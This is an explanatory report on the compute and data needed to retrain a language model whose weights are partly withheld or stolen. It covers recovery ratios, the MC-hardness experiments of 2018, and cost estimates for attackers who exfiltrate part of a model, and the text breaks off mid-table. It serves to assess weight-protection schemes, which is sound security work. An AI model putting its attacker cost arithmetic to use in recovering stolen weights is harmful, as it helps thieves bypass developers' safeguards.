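# The compute and data needed to restore a language model when part of its weights is missing

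## Partial possession of a model and how recovery cost is counted

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. Its abilities depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random. Training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Anyone who has all the weights and the hardware to run them can use the model without its developer, so developers guard them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights.

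Someone who gets only part of the weights has a model that works badly or not at all until they supply the rest. They cannot look up the missing numbers, so they have to train replacements. Withholding part of a model protects very little if this training takes little compute and data, but it is almost as good as withholding the whole model if the training takes nearly as much as building the model anew. Assessing the protection therefore requires counting both how much is missing and how much compute and data the repair takes.

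### Layers and the residual connection

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that all have the same shape. Text enters as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer in turn updates the vectors. An output matrix then turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

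A standard layer whose vectors have d entries has about 12d² parameters (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020). The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and d = 1,600, which gives about 1.47 billion parameters outside its embeddings. Each layer holds about 31 million of them, or roughly 2%.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

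x(i+1) = x(i) + F(x(i))

Here x(i) is the vector that enters layer i, and F is everything the layer computes with its own weights. The "+ x(i)" is the residual connection. (A real transformer layer makes two such additions, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block.) Because of this connection, someone who lacks layer i can set F to zero, and the vector passes unchanged to layer i+1. The predictions get worse, but the signal still reaches the end of the network, so training can start from this incomplete model.

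### Loss, perplexity and training compute

Training adjusts the model to give the actual next token in real text a higher probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20, or a loss of about 3.00, means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. An untrained model that gives equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8.

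The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The 6 comes from counting the work for one token. Running the model forwards takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2N. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as much, 4N.

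For a worked example, take Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

The formula leaves out the part of attention's compute that grows with text length. Kaplan and colleagues treat this part as small when d is well above a twelfth of the text length in tokens. They also leave the embeddings out of N, which *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) links to systematic errors for small models. For large models, neither omission matters much given how imprecise recovery estimates are.

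### Compute-optimal and overtrained models

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller one on more. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best split, and fitted the loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the penalty for finite model size, and the term with D is the penalty for finite training. Minimising L while holding 6ND fixed gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The fitted exponents are nearly equal, so the condition reduces to (D/N)^α = B/A, and the best number of tokens per parameter hardly depends on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives α ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85A, which reproduce the well-known ratio of about 20. A model trained at roughly that ratio is compute-optimal.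 Chinchilla was trained at exactly that ratio, and it beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same compute.

Developers now deliberately train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because extra training makes a small model better and a small model is cheaper to run for its many users. Such a model is called overtrained, a term that describes its training budget, not a defect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, at about 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with 286 for the earlier Llama 2 7B. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers 257 models whose developers state both parameter and training-token counts. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for ordinary models under 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10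 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, had a median of 1,640 tokens per parameter in use.

### How someone comes to hold part of a model

One way to come to hold part of a model is to join a network that deliberately splits it between participants. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing the layers between parties so that nobody could run or train the model without the others' consent. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version, in which many strangers pool their computers and each holds one pipeline stage, a consecutive block of layers. Each participant receives vectors from the previous stage, processes them and passes the results on. Long and colleagues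 expect about 10 to 100 stages, so if the stages are equal in size, a participant with one stage lacks between 90% and 99% of the model.

A developer may also publish some layers and keep the others secret. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement for organisations such as hospitals, which cannot send private data to an outside service but want to adapt a model to their own work. They run the model on their own machines, with some layers open to them and the rest locked inside secure hardware. One design locks only the final layer, which in a 32-layer model holds about 3% of the layer weights, while another locks every layer after the sixth, or about 81%.

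A thief may also get only part of a model because the transfer stops early. At two bytes per parameter, a model of Chinchilla's size takes up 140 gigabytes, all of which the thief has to move out through the developer's network. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes capping the total data that leaves the servers running the model, so that even an attacker in full control of them could not get everything out. If the transfer stops at 105 gigabytes, the thief lacks a quarter of the weights. Which quarter is missing depends on how the developer divided the files. It could be the last layers of the model or a slice of every matrix.

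### The withheld fraction and the recovery ratio

The withheld fraction, f, is the share of the model's parameters that the attacker does not have, or does not have in usable form:

f = missing parameters / all parameters

The clause about usable form covers weights that the attacker has copied but the developer or the network has scrambled. Because f only counts weights, two attackers with f = 0.25 can face quite different repairs if one lacks whole layers and the other lacks a few columns throughout the model.

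Recovery is the training that brings the partly missing model back to a stated level of performance, and the recovery ratio, r, sets its cost against the cost of starting over:

r = compute for recovery / compute to train an equally good model from scratch

If both runs train every weight of a model of the same size, N cancels out of 6ND and r is the ratio of their token counts. A recovery that needs 10% of the tokens then also needs 10% of the compute. MC-hardness, used by Martic and colleagues, is closely related to r. So is the excludability ratio of Long and colleagues, which also counts the compute an attacker uses to take part in the network.

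In principle r cannot exceed 1, since an attacker can always discard the partial weights and train from scratch. Any measured value is an upper bound because, as Martic and colleagues point out about their own results, there is probably a faster way to retrain that the experimenters did not find. A low measured r is therefore solid evidence that recovery takes little compute, but a high one may only mean that nobody has yet found a faster method.

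Whether an attacker can afford to recover a model depends on the absolute cost as well as the ratio. Long and colleagues think that a ratio above 0.1 would make recovering a very large model too expensive for individual attackers and small coalitions. That seems plausible for those attackers, but a government or a rival laboratory could well afford a tenth of the cost of a large training run.

Two alternatives to recovery need none of the original model's weights. Pretraining from scratch, which has r = 1 by definition, means training a new model from random weights on a large body of text. Distillation through an API means sending prompts to the developer's paid interface and training another model to reproduce the answers.

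### Choices that change the ratio

The definition of r does not specify what level of performance counts as recovered, what the attacker has besides the partial weights, or exactly what training from scratch requires. Each of these can change the result by a large factor, and published figures are based on different choices.

The compute needed for recovery depends partly on the target. A strict target is the original loss or perplexity, perhaps with a small tolerance. Even modest changes to the target can change the compute needed. Long and colleagues retrained a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters whose layers they had made incompatible with one another. Getting back to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute of training from scratch to the same perplexity, and getting to 17 took roughly 80%.

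A looser version counts a model as recovered once its loss has fallen, say, 90% of the way from the untrained loss to the final one. This is still well short of full recovery. With an untrained loss of 10.8 and a final loss of 3.00, the 90% mark is a loss of 3.78, or a perplexity of 44 where the original had 20. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power of 0.05, provided the developer picks the best model size for each budget. On that curve, an attacker with none of the weights could reach a loss of 3.78 with about 1% of the compute needed to reach 3.00. A recovery experiment that compared the compute used to reach the 90% mark with the compute for the full original training would therefore show a large saving even if the stolen weights contributed nothing. Martic and colleagues avoid this by dividing the recovery compute by the compute originally needed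 to reach the same 90% mark.

Benchmark scores are closer to what an attacker wants, but guessing can keep them well above zero. Huang, Li and colleagues measure recovery by dividing the replica's score by the original's. In their tests on Llama 2 70B, replicas that recovered practically nothing on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, still kept about 60% of the original's score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. Guessing gets half of those questions right, so a replica can show 60% recovery on such a test without having recovered any of the original's ability.

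The attacker's other resources matter just as much. Martic and colleagues assume the worst case for the defender, in which the attacker has the entire training set and everything else except the missing parameters. Developers rarely publish their training data, so a thief may have only public text. The buyer of a partly released model, however, can query the complete model as often as they like and, in the setting of Huang, Li and colleagues, can also read the vectors that come out of the locked layers. This is a big advantage because an attacker with pairs of inputs and outputs for the missing block can train a replacement for that block alone and check it directly, instead of inferring what it should do from errors in the network's final output. Someone whose download stopped halfway has neither the queries nor the vectors, unless the developer also sells access to the same model.

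The denominator is where overtraining comes in. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker could repair a damaged Llama 3 8B by training all of it on 80 billion tokens. That costs 3.8 × 10²¹ operations. Whether this is a bargain depends on the comparison:

| Training run used as the denominator | Compute | r |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's actual run: 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.5% |
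| Cheapest run with the same loss: about 34 billion parameters, 680 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Compute-optimal run at the same size: 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 50% |

The middle row follows from the loss formula above with α = β = 0.35 and B = 2.85A. It is a rough estimate because it extrapolates the formula far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. It is the row that fits the definition of r, since it gives the compute needed to train an equally good model. The bottom row compares the repaired model with a clearly worse one, which makes recovery look far more compute-intensive than it is. Meta's actual budget is the right comparison for an attacker who needs a model this small, for example to run it on cheap hardware, because the 34-billion-parameter substitute would use about four times as much compute per token.

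## The first experiments on completing a partly missing network

Much of the vocabulary for describing the compute and data needed for recovery comes from *Scaling shared model governance* (2018), in which Martic and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether several organisations could jointly control a neural network if each held only part of it. Cryptography already offered two methods of joint control. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other. Both slow training by several orders of magnitude. Splitting the layers between the parties takes little more compute than ordinary training, but it is secure only if each party would need a lot of compute or data to rebuild the layers it lacks.

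### The model completion problem and MC-hardness

Martic and colleagues turned this condition into something they could measure. In the model completion problem, an attacker has some of a trained network's parameters and the whole training set (or, for a network that learns by playing a game, the game itself). The problem is to find out how much training the attacker needs to get back to the original performance. Their measure, MC-hardness, is

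MC-hardness(α) = E[C_retrain(α)] / E[C_train(α)]

The performance level α runs from 0, for an untrained network, to 1, for the finished one. If an untrained agent scores 100 points in a game and the finished agent 1,100, then α = 0.8 means 900 points. C_train(α) is the training the original network needed to reach level α, and C_retrain(α) is the training the attacker needs to reach the same level with the fastest known retraining procedure. E is the average over repeated runs, which differ because the new weights start from random values.

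The denominator also depends on α, so a hardness of 0.2 at α = 0.8 means a fifth of the training that originally got the network to that level, which is less than a fifth of the whole run. Hardness can fall as the target gets stricter, and did in some of the experiments.

Like the recovery ratio, MC-hardness runs from 0 to 1. Its measured values are upper bounds because the experiments tried only four retraining procedures. Martic and colleagues also name advantages their simulated attacker lacked. A party to a split model might have saved vectors that passed through it earlier, or slipped its own examples into the training data.

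### Four retraining procedures

In each experiment, they reset one layer (or one block of layers) to random values and retrained. They used two main procedures. Joint training updates every weight in the network, while frozen training updates only the replacement layer and leaves the weights the attacker already has unchanged. Freezing protects the stolen weights from damage while the new layer's output is still noisy, but it also forces the new layer to fit the rest of the network exactly, because the other layers can't adjust to it.

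Their third procedure replaces the missing layer with a different structure, such as two layers. This did worse than keeping the original structure and often failed to reach full performance. The fourth draws the new weights' starting values from a different random distribution, which made no significant difference. They tried these two procedures only on A3C, one of the game-playing agents.

### Image classifiers

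AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and needs few parameters. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, so it can be enormous. Martic and colleagues trained the network for 120,000 batches of 256 images on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They then reset seven of its eight layers, one at a time. These are the median results for joint training:

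| Layer reset | Share of all parameters | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 0.14% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Convolutional 2 | 2.4% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Convolutional 3 | 3.4% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Convolutional 4 | 5.2% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Convolutional 5 | 3.4% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4.1% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
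| Fully connected 2 | 65% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Full recovery took about 0.4 of the original training, whichever layer was missing. If the original run needed nearly all of its 120,000 batches to reach its final performance, the attacker needed about 45,000 to 50,000. That is about 12 million images, or nine to ten passes through ImageNet. Getting 80% of the way to full recovery took much less, between 0.08 and 0.22 of the original training.

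Frozen training failed on AlexNet. At α = 0.8 and above, it scored 1.00 for every layer, so the attacker gained nothing over starting from scratch. This is a little surprising because the original layer is a perfect solution, but retraining did not recover it in the time allowed.

ResNet50 is a later and deeper classifier with residual connections, which also let a vector pass a missing transformer layer unchanged. Joint training scored 0.34 to 0.36 for full recovery, with missing pieces that ranged from 9,536 parameters to about 6 million. At α = 0.8 the score fell to between 0.02 and 0.10. Frozen training worked much better than on AlexNet. At α = 0.9 it scored 0.02 to 0.15, against 0.04 to 0.39 for joint training, though it still scored 1.00 for full recovery. Martic and colleagues suggest that residual networks are easier to repair because each layer adds to the features it receives instead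 of replacing them, so no single layer is the only source of any one kind of feature.

These figures count batches. Each batch takes less computation when some weights are frozen than when all are trained together, so the figures understate the advantage of freezing in the cases where it works.

### Game-playing agents

The game experiments gave less uniform results. A3C learns to play Atari games from the screen image. It has three convolutional layers, a large fully connected layer and two small output layers called heads: the policy head picks the next action, and the value head estimates how many points are still to come. Martic and colleagues trained a separate agent on each game for 50 million steps, repeated this with 10 random seeds, and averaged over 44 games after leaving out those that the original agent played badly. For full recovery the medians were:

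| Layer reset | Share of all parameters | Joint training | Frozen training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 0.65% | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Convolutional 2 | 2.6% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Convolutional 3 | 2.9% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Fully connected | 93% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Policy head | 0.73% | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Value head | 0.04% | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Losing the first layer was almost as bad as losing everything. Every later layer works on the output of the first, so a reset there makes all the later activations wrong. Martic and colleagues think this may also send misleading corrections to the later layers and slow the training down. That would explain why freezing helped for the first two layers, where it keeps the good weights out of harm's way. (Their text has freezing ahead from the third convolutional layer onward, but the tables in their appendix show it ahead at full recovery only for the first two.)

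Rainbow, another Atari agent, keeps a replay buffer of its last million moves and learns from it repeatedly. This let the researchers measure the effect of losing weights separately from the effect of losing data. When they emptied the buffer before retraining, restoring any one of the three convolutional layers took about 0.70 of the original training. When they kept the buffer, which was full of games played by the finished agent, the fraction fell to 0.52 for the first layer and 0.39 for the other two. The attacker had the same weights in both cases, so good data alone saved between a quarter and almost half of the retraining.

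The last agent, IMPALA, learned 28 three-dimensional levels at once over a billion steps. Its medians for full recovery under joint training ranged from 0.39 to 0.51, but individual runs on one layer varied from 0.26 to 0.84, so the results are too noisy to rank the layers.

Martic and colleagues conclude that game-playing agents are harder to complete than image classifiers, because a damaged agent plays badly and must learn to reach useful experience again. The Rainbow results support this, but the A3C results do so only partly. With joint training, A3C's fully connected layer and both heads took less training to restore than any layer of either image classifier.

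### Missing parameters and the learning-rate schedule

In AlexNet, the resources needed to restore a missing layer hardly depended on how many parameters it held. Full recovery took 0.41 for the second fully connected layer, which holds about 65% of the parameters, and 0.39 for the first convolutional layer, which holds about 0.14%, a 480-fold difference in size. If the network's knowledge were spread evenly over its parameters, the resources needed should have grown in proportion to the number missing.

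Martic and colleagues then made every AlexNet layer 50% wider or 50% narrower, which gave networks of 54.7 million and 7.5 million parameters. MC-hardness did not change significantly. This is evidence about the effect of model size, but it bears less on the effect of the missing fraction, because scaling every layer keeps each layer's share of the parameters roughly the same. The largest layer had 69% of the parameters in the wider network and 56% in the narrower one.

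The flat 0.4 may also have a mundane explanation, which Martic and colleagues do not discuss but which can be inferred from the training schedules in their appendix. The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the weights. In these image experiments it stayed constant for long stretches and then dropped tenfold. Performance typically jumps just after such a drop because smaller steps let the weights settle. In AlexNet's original training, the rate dropped at 60,000, 90,000 and 105,000 batches. In retraining, the first two drops came earlier, at 30,000 and 45,000 batches.

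At α = 0.9 the hardness was 0.5 for every layer in every run. That is exactly 30,000 divided by 60,000, as it would be if both the original network and the repaired one crossed the 90% mark at their first drop. For full recovery, suppose that the original network reached its final performance somewhere between its last drop and the end of training, and that the repaired one got there just after its second drop:

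45,000 / 120,000 = 0.375 and 45,000 / 105,000 = 0.43

The measured medians range from 0.39 to 0.44. ResNet50 fits the same pattern. Its retraining had a single drop, at 20,000 batches, which is 0.35 of about 57,000 batches, a point near the end of the original 60,000-batch run.

If this is right, the ratio for full recovery mostly reflects when the experimenters had scheduled the drop in learning rate. Repairs that were ready after 10,000 and 40,000 batches would both have had to wait for the drop at batch 45,000. The nearly equal ratios for the largest and smallest layers are then weak evidence that the missing fraction does not matter. An attacker who lowered the learning rate sooner might have finished sooner, at least for the easier layers. The published numbers can't settle this, but rerunning AlexNet with several retraining schedules would, and it would take little compute.

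Two other results are harder to attribute to sudden drops in the learning rate. At α = 0.8, repairing AlexNet's first convolutional layer took 0.20 of the original training run, and repairing its largest layer took 0.22. The original run lasted at most 120,000 batches, so both repairs took no more than 26,400 batches and finished before the first drop in the retraining schedule. Layers did differ at this level, but the differences didn't follow size. The third and fifth convolutional layers have almost the same number of parameters, yet they took 0.13 and 0.08. A3C had no sudden drops because its learning rate fell linearly to zero. Under joint training, restoring a layer with 0.65% of its parameters took nearly three times as much retraining as restoring one with 93%. In these networks, the amount of retraining depended much more on which layer was missing than on how many parameters it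 had.

### From image and game networks to language models

These results do not show that a language model missing 65% of its weights could be restored with 40% of its training compute. In AlexNet, that 65% was one layer of eight, and the attacker kept the other seven. Transformer layers are all about the same size, so withholding 65% of the largest GPT-2 would mean withholding 31 of its 48 layers. Martic and colleagues never removed several separate layers at once, so their results cannot show how the required compute rises as more layers go missing. They also cannot separate the effect of a layer's size from the effects of its position and function, which would be much easier in a language model with identical layers.

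The closest of these experiments to a missing transformer layer is a variant of one on ResNet50. Some of that network's residual connections have weights, which the main experiments reset along with the rest of the block. In the variant, the researchers reset the last of the tested blocks but kept its residual connection intact. A transformer's residual connections have no weights, so they always stay intact when a layer is missing. Keeping the connection lowered the requirement for reaching α = 0.9 from 0.39 to 0.18 under joint training, and from 0.15 to 0.09 under frozen training. It made no difference to the requirement for full recovery, though the learning-rate schedule may have hidden an effect.

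A thief can also end up with an incomplete slice of a layer. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) tested something similar by deleting filters inside the layers of the image classifier VGG-19. Top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's five best guesses) fell by up to 30 percentage points. One pass through the training data brought it back to within a point of the original, and further passes added little. In one or the other of the two most important layers, repeated rounds of deletion, each taking another quarter of the filters, left only about 20% of them. The network still recovered most of its accuracy, though the gap to the original grew slightly as more filters were deleted. The deleted filters were never restored, so the experiment measures how well the remaining ones can take over.

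*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) suggests why the number of missing parameters predicts so little about how hard a network is to restore. It tests trained networks by resetting a layer either to its values from before training or to new random values, without any retraining. Resetting some layers hardly affects the network, while resetting others ruins it. An attacker who lacks a layer would normally have to use random values, as in the second test, because the layer's values from before training are as secret as its final ones.

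The simulated attacker also had the full training set, which few thieves would have. Rainbow's buffer suggests that access to data could matter as much as the choice of retraining method. Martic and colleagues describe how damaged agents have to play well to get good data. A language model that learns from a fixed body of text does not have this problem, but the problem could arise when restoring abilities that the model acquired by reinforcement learning.

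### Later uses of the measure

Few later papers seem to have measured MC-hardness, but the idea behind it has had some use. An early reply came from Rohin Shah in *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018), who pointed out that a party to a split model has to pay its share of the joint training before it can cheat. Call the full training cost C. With two equal parties, one that pays 0.5C and then retrains from scratch spends 1.5C, three times what it would have spent honestly. Shah doubted that it is safe to assume nobody would do this. With N parties the honest share is only C/N, and an attacker with recovery ratio r spends

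C/N + rC = (1 + rN) × C/N

or 1 + rN times the honest share. At r = 0.4 that is 1.8 times for two parties and 41 times for a hundred, so the deterrent grows with the number of participants. A party to a hundred-way split also lacks 99% of the model, for which 0.4 is probably too low. Shah thought the scheme would be stronger still if each party could keep its own training data secret, though it was not clear how to train a model that way.

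Networks of strangers who train a model together need the same kind of guarantee. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) sets the strictest possible standard, which is that nobody should be able to extract a usable model with less compute than training one from scratch would take. Long and colleagues use a far less demanding threshold of 0.1. They do not cite the 2018 paper, and in place of α they require the attacker's model to come within a set tolerance of the original, for example 0.5 points of perplexity. They also count the resources the attacker uses to take part, which fits Shah's argument.

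Long and colleagues also describe an attacker who collects a large part of the weights, keeps them fixed and trains the rest. They express the compute this would take as an unknown fraction of the full training compute and do not measure it. The 2018 experiments tested the same procedure on two image classifiers, and it never fully restored the original performance of either.

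## Estimating the cost from the arithmetic of training

The experiments by Martic and colleagues covered small image classifiers and game-playing agents. For a large language model, we can make a first estimate of the compute needed for recovery by multiplying the compute per token by the number of tokens. We can calculate the compute per token fairly accurately, but the number of tokens is much less certain, and reasonable-looking assumptions about it differ by a factor of about 100. All the recovery figures calculated below are estimates, not measurements.

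### Compute per token

Training takes 6N operations per token, 4N of them in the backward pass. An attacker who already has most of the weights can skip some of those 4N, depending on which computations each weight matrix requires.

Take a matrix W with n entries. In the forward pass it turns an incoming vector x into y = Wx, which takes 2n operations. The backward pass works with gradients. The gradient for a quantity is the rate at which the loss changes when that quantity changes. When the backward pass reaches W, it already has the gradient for y, and it does two further multiplications of 2n operations each:

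gradient for x = Wᵀ × (gradient for y)

gradient for W = (gradient for y) × xᵀ

The optimizer uses the gradient for W to update the matrix, and the layer below uses the gradient for x to compute its own gradients. Across all the matrices, the forward pass, the gradients passed down and the gradients for weights each take 2N FLOPs per token, for a total of 6N. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the total this way.

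Now suppose the attacker freezes the known weights and trains only the replacement layers. Frozen weights need no weight gradients. *SlimFit* (2023) works through a three-layer network with a frozen middle layer, and gradients still have to pass down through that layer to reach the trainable one below it. Below the lowest trainable layer, though, nothing needs a gradient. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves that the backward pass can stop there. With t for the share of the model above the gap, the operations per parameter and token are:

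| Part of the model | Share | Forward pass | Gradients passed down | Weight gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers above the gap | t | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Replacement layers | f | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Frozen layers below the gap | 1 − f − t | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Adding these up gives

compute per token ≈ 2N + 2fN + 2(f + t)N

This is very slightly too high, because the lowest replacement layer has no reason to pass a gradient further down. (Epoch AI, a research group, makes the same correction for the first layer of any network.)

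With f = 0.1, the result is 2.4N if the missing layers are at the top of the model and 4.2N if they are at the bottom. Joint training takes 6N wherever the gap is. A thief who lacks a slice of every matrix also needs about 4.2N, since some of the missing weights are in the lowest layer. The formula agrees with a figure for LoRA, which freezes a model and trains a small add-on to each matrix. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts LoRA's compute at slightly more than two thirds of full training, or just over 4N.

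Freezing can therefore save at most a factor of three, because every token must still pass forward through the whole model. Savings in practice can be much smaller. In *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training*, Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 32 processors, each of which updated only part of the weights between synchronizations. They matched the perplexity of a comparable method with 15% fewer operations. Their result is evidence about the computation saved by partial updates, but it doesn't test recovery, because no weights were missing and the processors together trained the whole model.

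Freezing also uses more compute overall if it makes the repair need many more tokens. For a gap of 10% at the top, joint training uses less compute if it needs less than 40% as many tokens as frozen training. For a gap at the bottom, the threshold is 70%. With AlexNet, frozen training saved nothing at the stricter targets, which shows that the extra training can outweigh the saving per token.

An attacker can reduce the compute per token below 2N in two ways. The first is to make several passes over the same text, store the vectors that enter the gap, and skip the lower layers after the first pass. For 140 billion tokens, each with a vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers, this takes about 2.3 petabytes of storage. The second is to train the missing block on its own, which takes about 6fN per token, or 0.6N at f = 0.1, but requires input-output pairs for that block. A thief with only the stolen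 weights has no such pairs, so a recovery ratio of 1% would have to come almost entirely from needing fewer tokens.

### Twenty tokens per missing parameter

The simplest guess is that each missing parameter needs the compute-optimal 20 tokens and the known parameters need none:

recovery tokens = 20fN

If a fraction f of a model's N weights is missing and the attacker trains all the weights jointly on 20fN tokens, the compute is 6N × 20fN = 120fN². A compute-optimal run from scratch takes 120N², so restoring the model takes a fraction f of that compute. Freezing the known weights lowers the fraction to f(1 + 2f + t)/3, where t is the fraction of the weights that lie above the gap. For f = 0.1, this is 4% with the gap at the top of the model and 7% with the gap at the bottom.

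As an example, take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The attacker lacks a tenth of it, or 7 billion parameters. The rule gives

20 × (7 × 10⁹) = 1.4 × 10¹¹, or 140 billion tokens

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.9 × 10²² operations

At an assumed round figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ sustained operations per second per chip, this would take about 1,700 chip-days, or under two days on 1,000 chips. The text would not be hard to find. The public web-text collection that Liew and Kato used for the transfer experiments described below has 368 billion tokens.

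How large a saving this is depends on the denominator, as with the smaller Llama model earlier:

| Training run used as the denominator | Compute | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal run at the same size: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 10% |
| Cheapest run with the same loss: about 180 billion parameters, 3.6 trillion tokens | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5% |
| The developer's actual run: 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.9% |

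The middle row uses the same fitted loss formula as before, with the same warning about extrapolation.

The weak point in this estimate is the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio is best for training a whole model with limited compute, but there's no particular reason why it should also be enough to make a new layer as good as the one it replaces. The example model was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter. If its replacement layers need the same ratio, the attacker has to train on 1.5 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²³ operations, or 10% of the developer's actual compute. The 0.9% figure therefore assumes that new layers can match overtrained ones with about a tenth of the tokens per parameter.

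A replacement layer could need less data than the original layer did, because the other layers already turn text into useful vectors and turn vectors into predictions. It gets sensible inputs and fairly precise corrections from the beginning, whereas every layer in the original run spent its early training among other untrained layers. But an overtrained model's loss improves very slowly late in training, and the missing layers held some of what produced those last improvements. My guess is that the amount needed is closer to 20 tokens per missing parameter for a loose target and closer to 214 for the original loss.

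### Counting the missing bits

The compute can also be estimated from the number of bits to be recovered. This estimate is adapted from a comment under *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, a forum post about stopping stolen weights at a data centre's internet connection. In it, a thief reconstructs an entire model from its answers. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with N parameters has 16N bits. If each forward pass reveals R bits, the thief needs 16N/R passes of about 2N operations each, or about 32N²/R operations in total. For R = 1, this is the same order of magnitude as the 120N² operations of a compute-optimal training run. An overtrained model takes far more compute to train but has no more bits to recover, so reconstructing it takes a much smaller fraction of its training compute.

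For a partly missing model, let b be the number of bits the attacker has to restore per missing parameter, and R the number of bits learned per token:

recovery tokens = (b/R) × fN

This has the same form as the 20-token rule, with b/R in place of 20. The forum's figure of 16 bits per parameter and a rate of one bit per token give 16 tokens per missing parameter, but neither input is well established.

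Each weight takes up sixteen bits on disk but probably holds much less useful information. The attacker doesn't need the original weights, only weights that work equally well. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on synthetic facts and found that the models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences, which a model can only memorize, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

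In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that such figures partly reflect how long and how well the experimenters trained. They note that the 2-bit result needed 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that 100 exposures gave only 1 bit. With up to 40,000 exposures and extensive tuning, they found that the number of random facts a one-layer model can memorize grows exponentially with the width of its vectors. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, so applying this result to a 70-billion-parameter model is a large extrapolation. Capacity is also only an upper limit on what the attacker has to restore, which is the information the missing layers held. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) finds that the information in compute-optimal models grows more slowly than their size, which suggests that b is lower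 for larger models.

The number of bits learned per token is even harder to estimate. Thinking Machines gives a typical loss of around 1 bit per token for language-model datasets and treats it as an upper bound on what there is to memorize. Most of that bit is unpredictable detail, such as which of two synonyms a writer happened to choose. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) estimates what a model really absorbs as the area between its loss curve and its final loss. With the loss formula used earlier, in which the penalty for finite training is B/D^β, the area for a run of D tokens is

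β/(1 − β) × (B/D^β) × D

For β = 0.35, this averages 0.54 times the final penalty per token. If that penalty is 0.1 (an assumed value, in the natural-logarithm units of the loss), the model absorbs about 0.054 units per token, or 0.08 bits. At that rate, restoring 2 bits per missing parameter takes 25 tokens. The agreement with the 20-token rule is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 0.1 is already meant to describe a compute-optimal run.

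For the example model with a tenth of its weights missing, joint training would then take:

| Assumption | Tokens per missing parameter | Total tokens | Operations | Share of the actual run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
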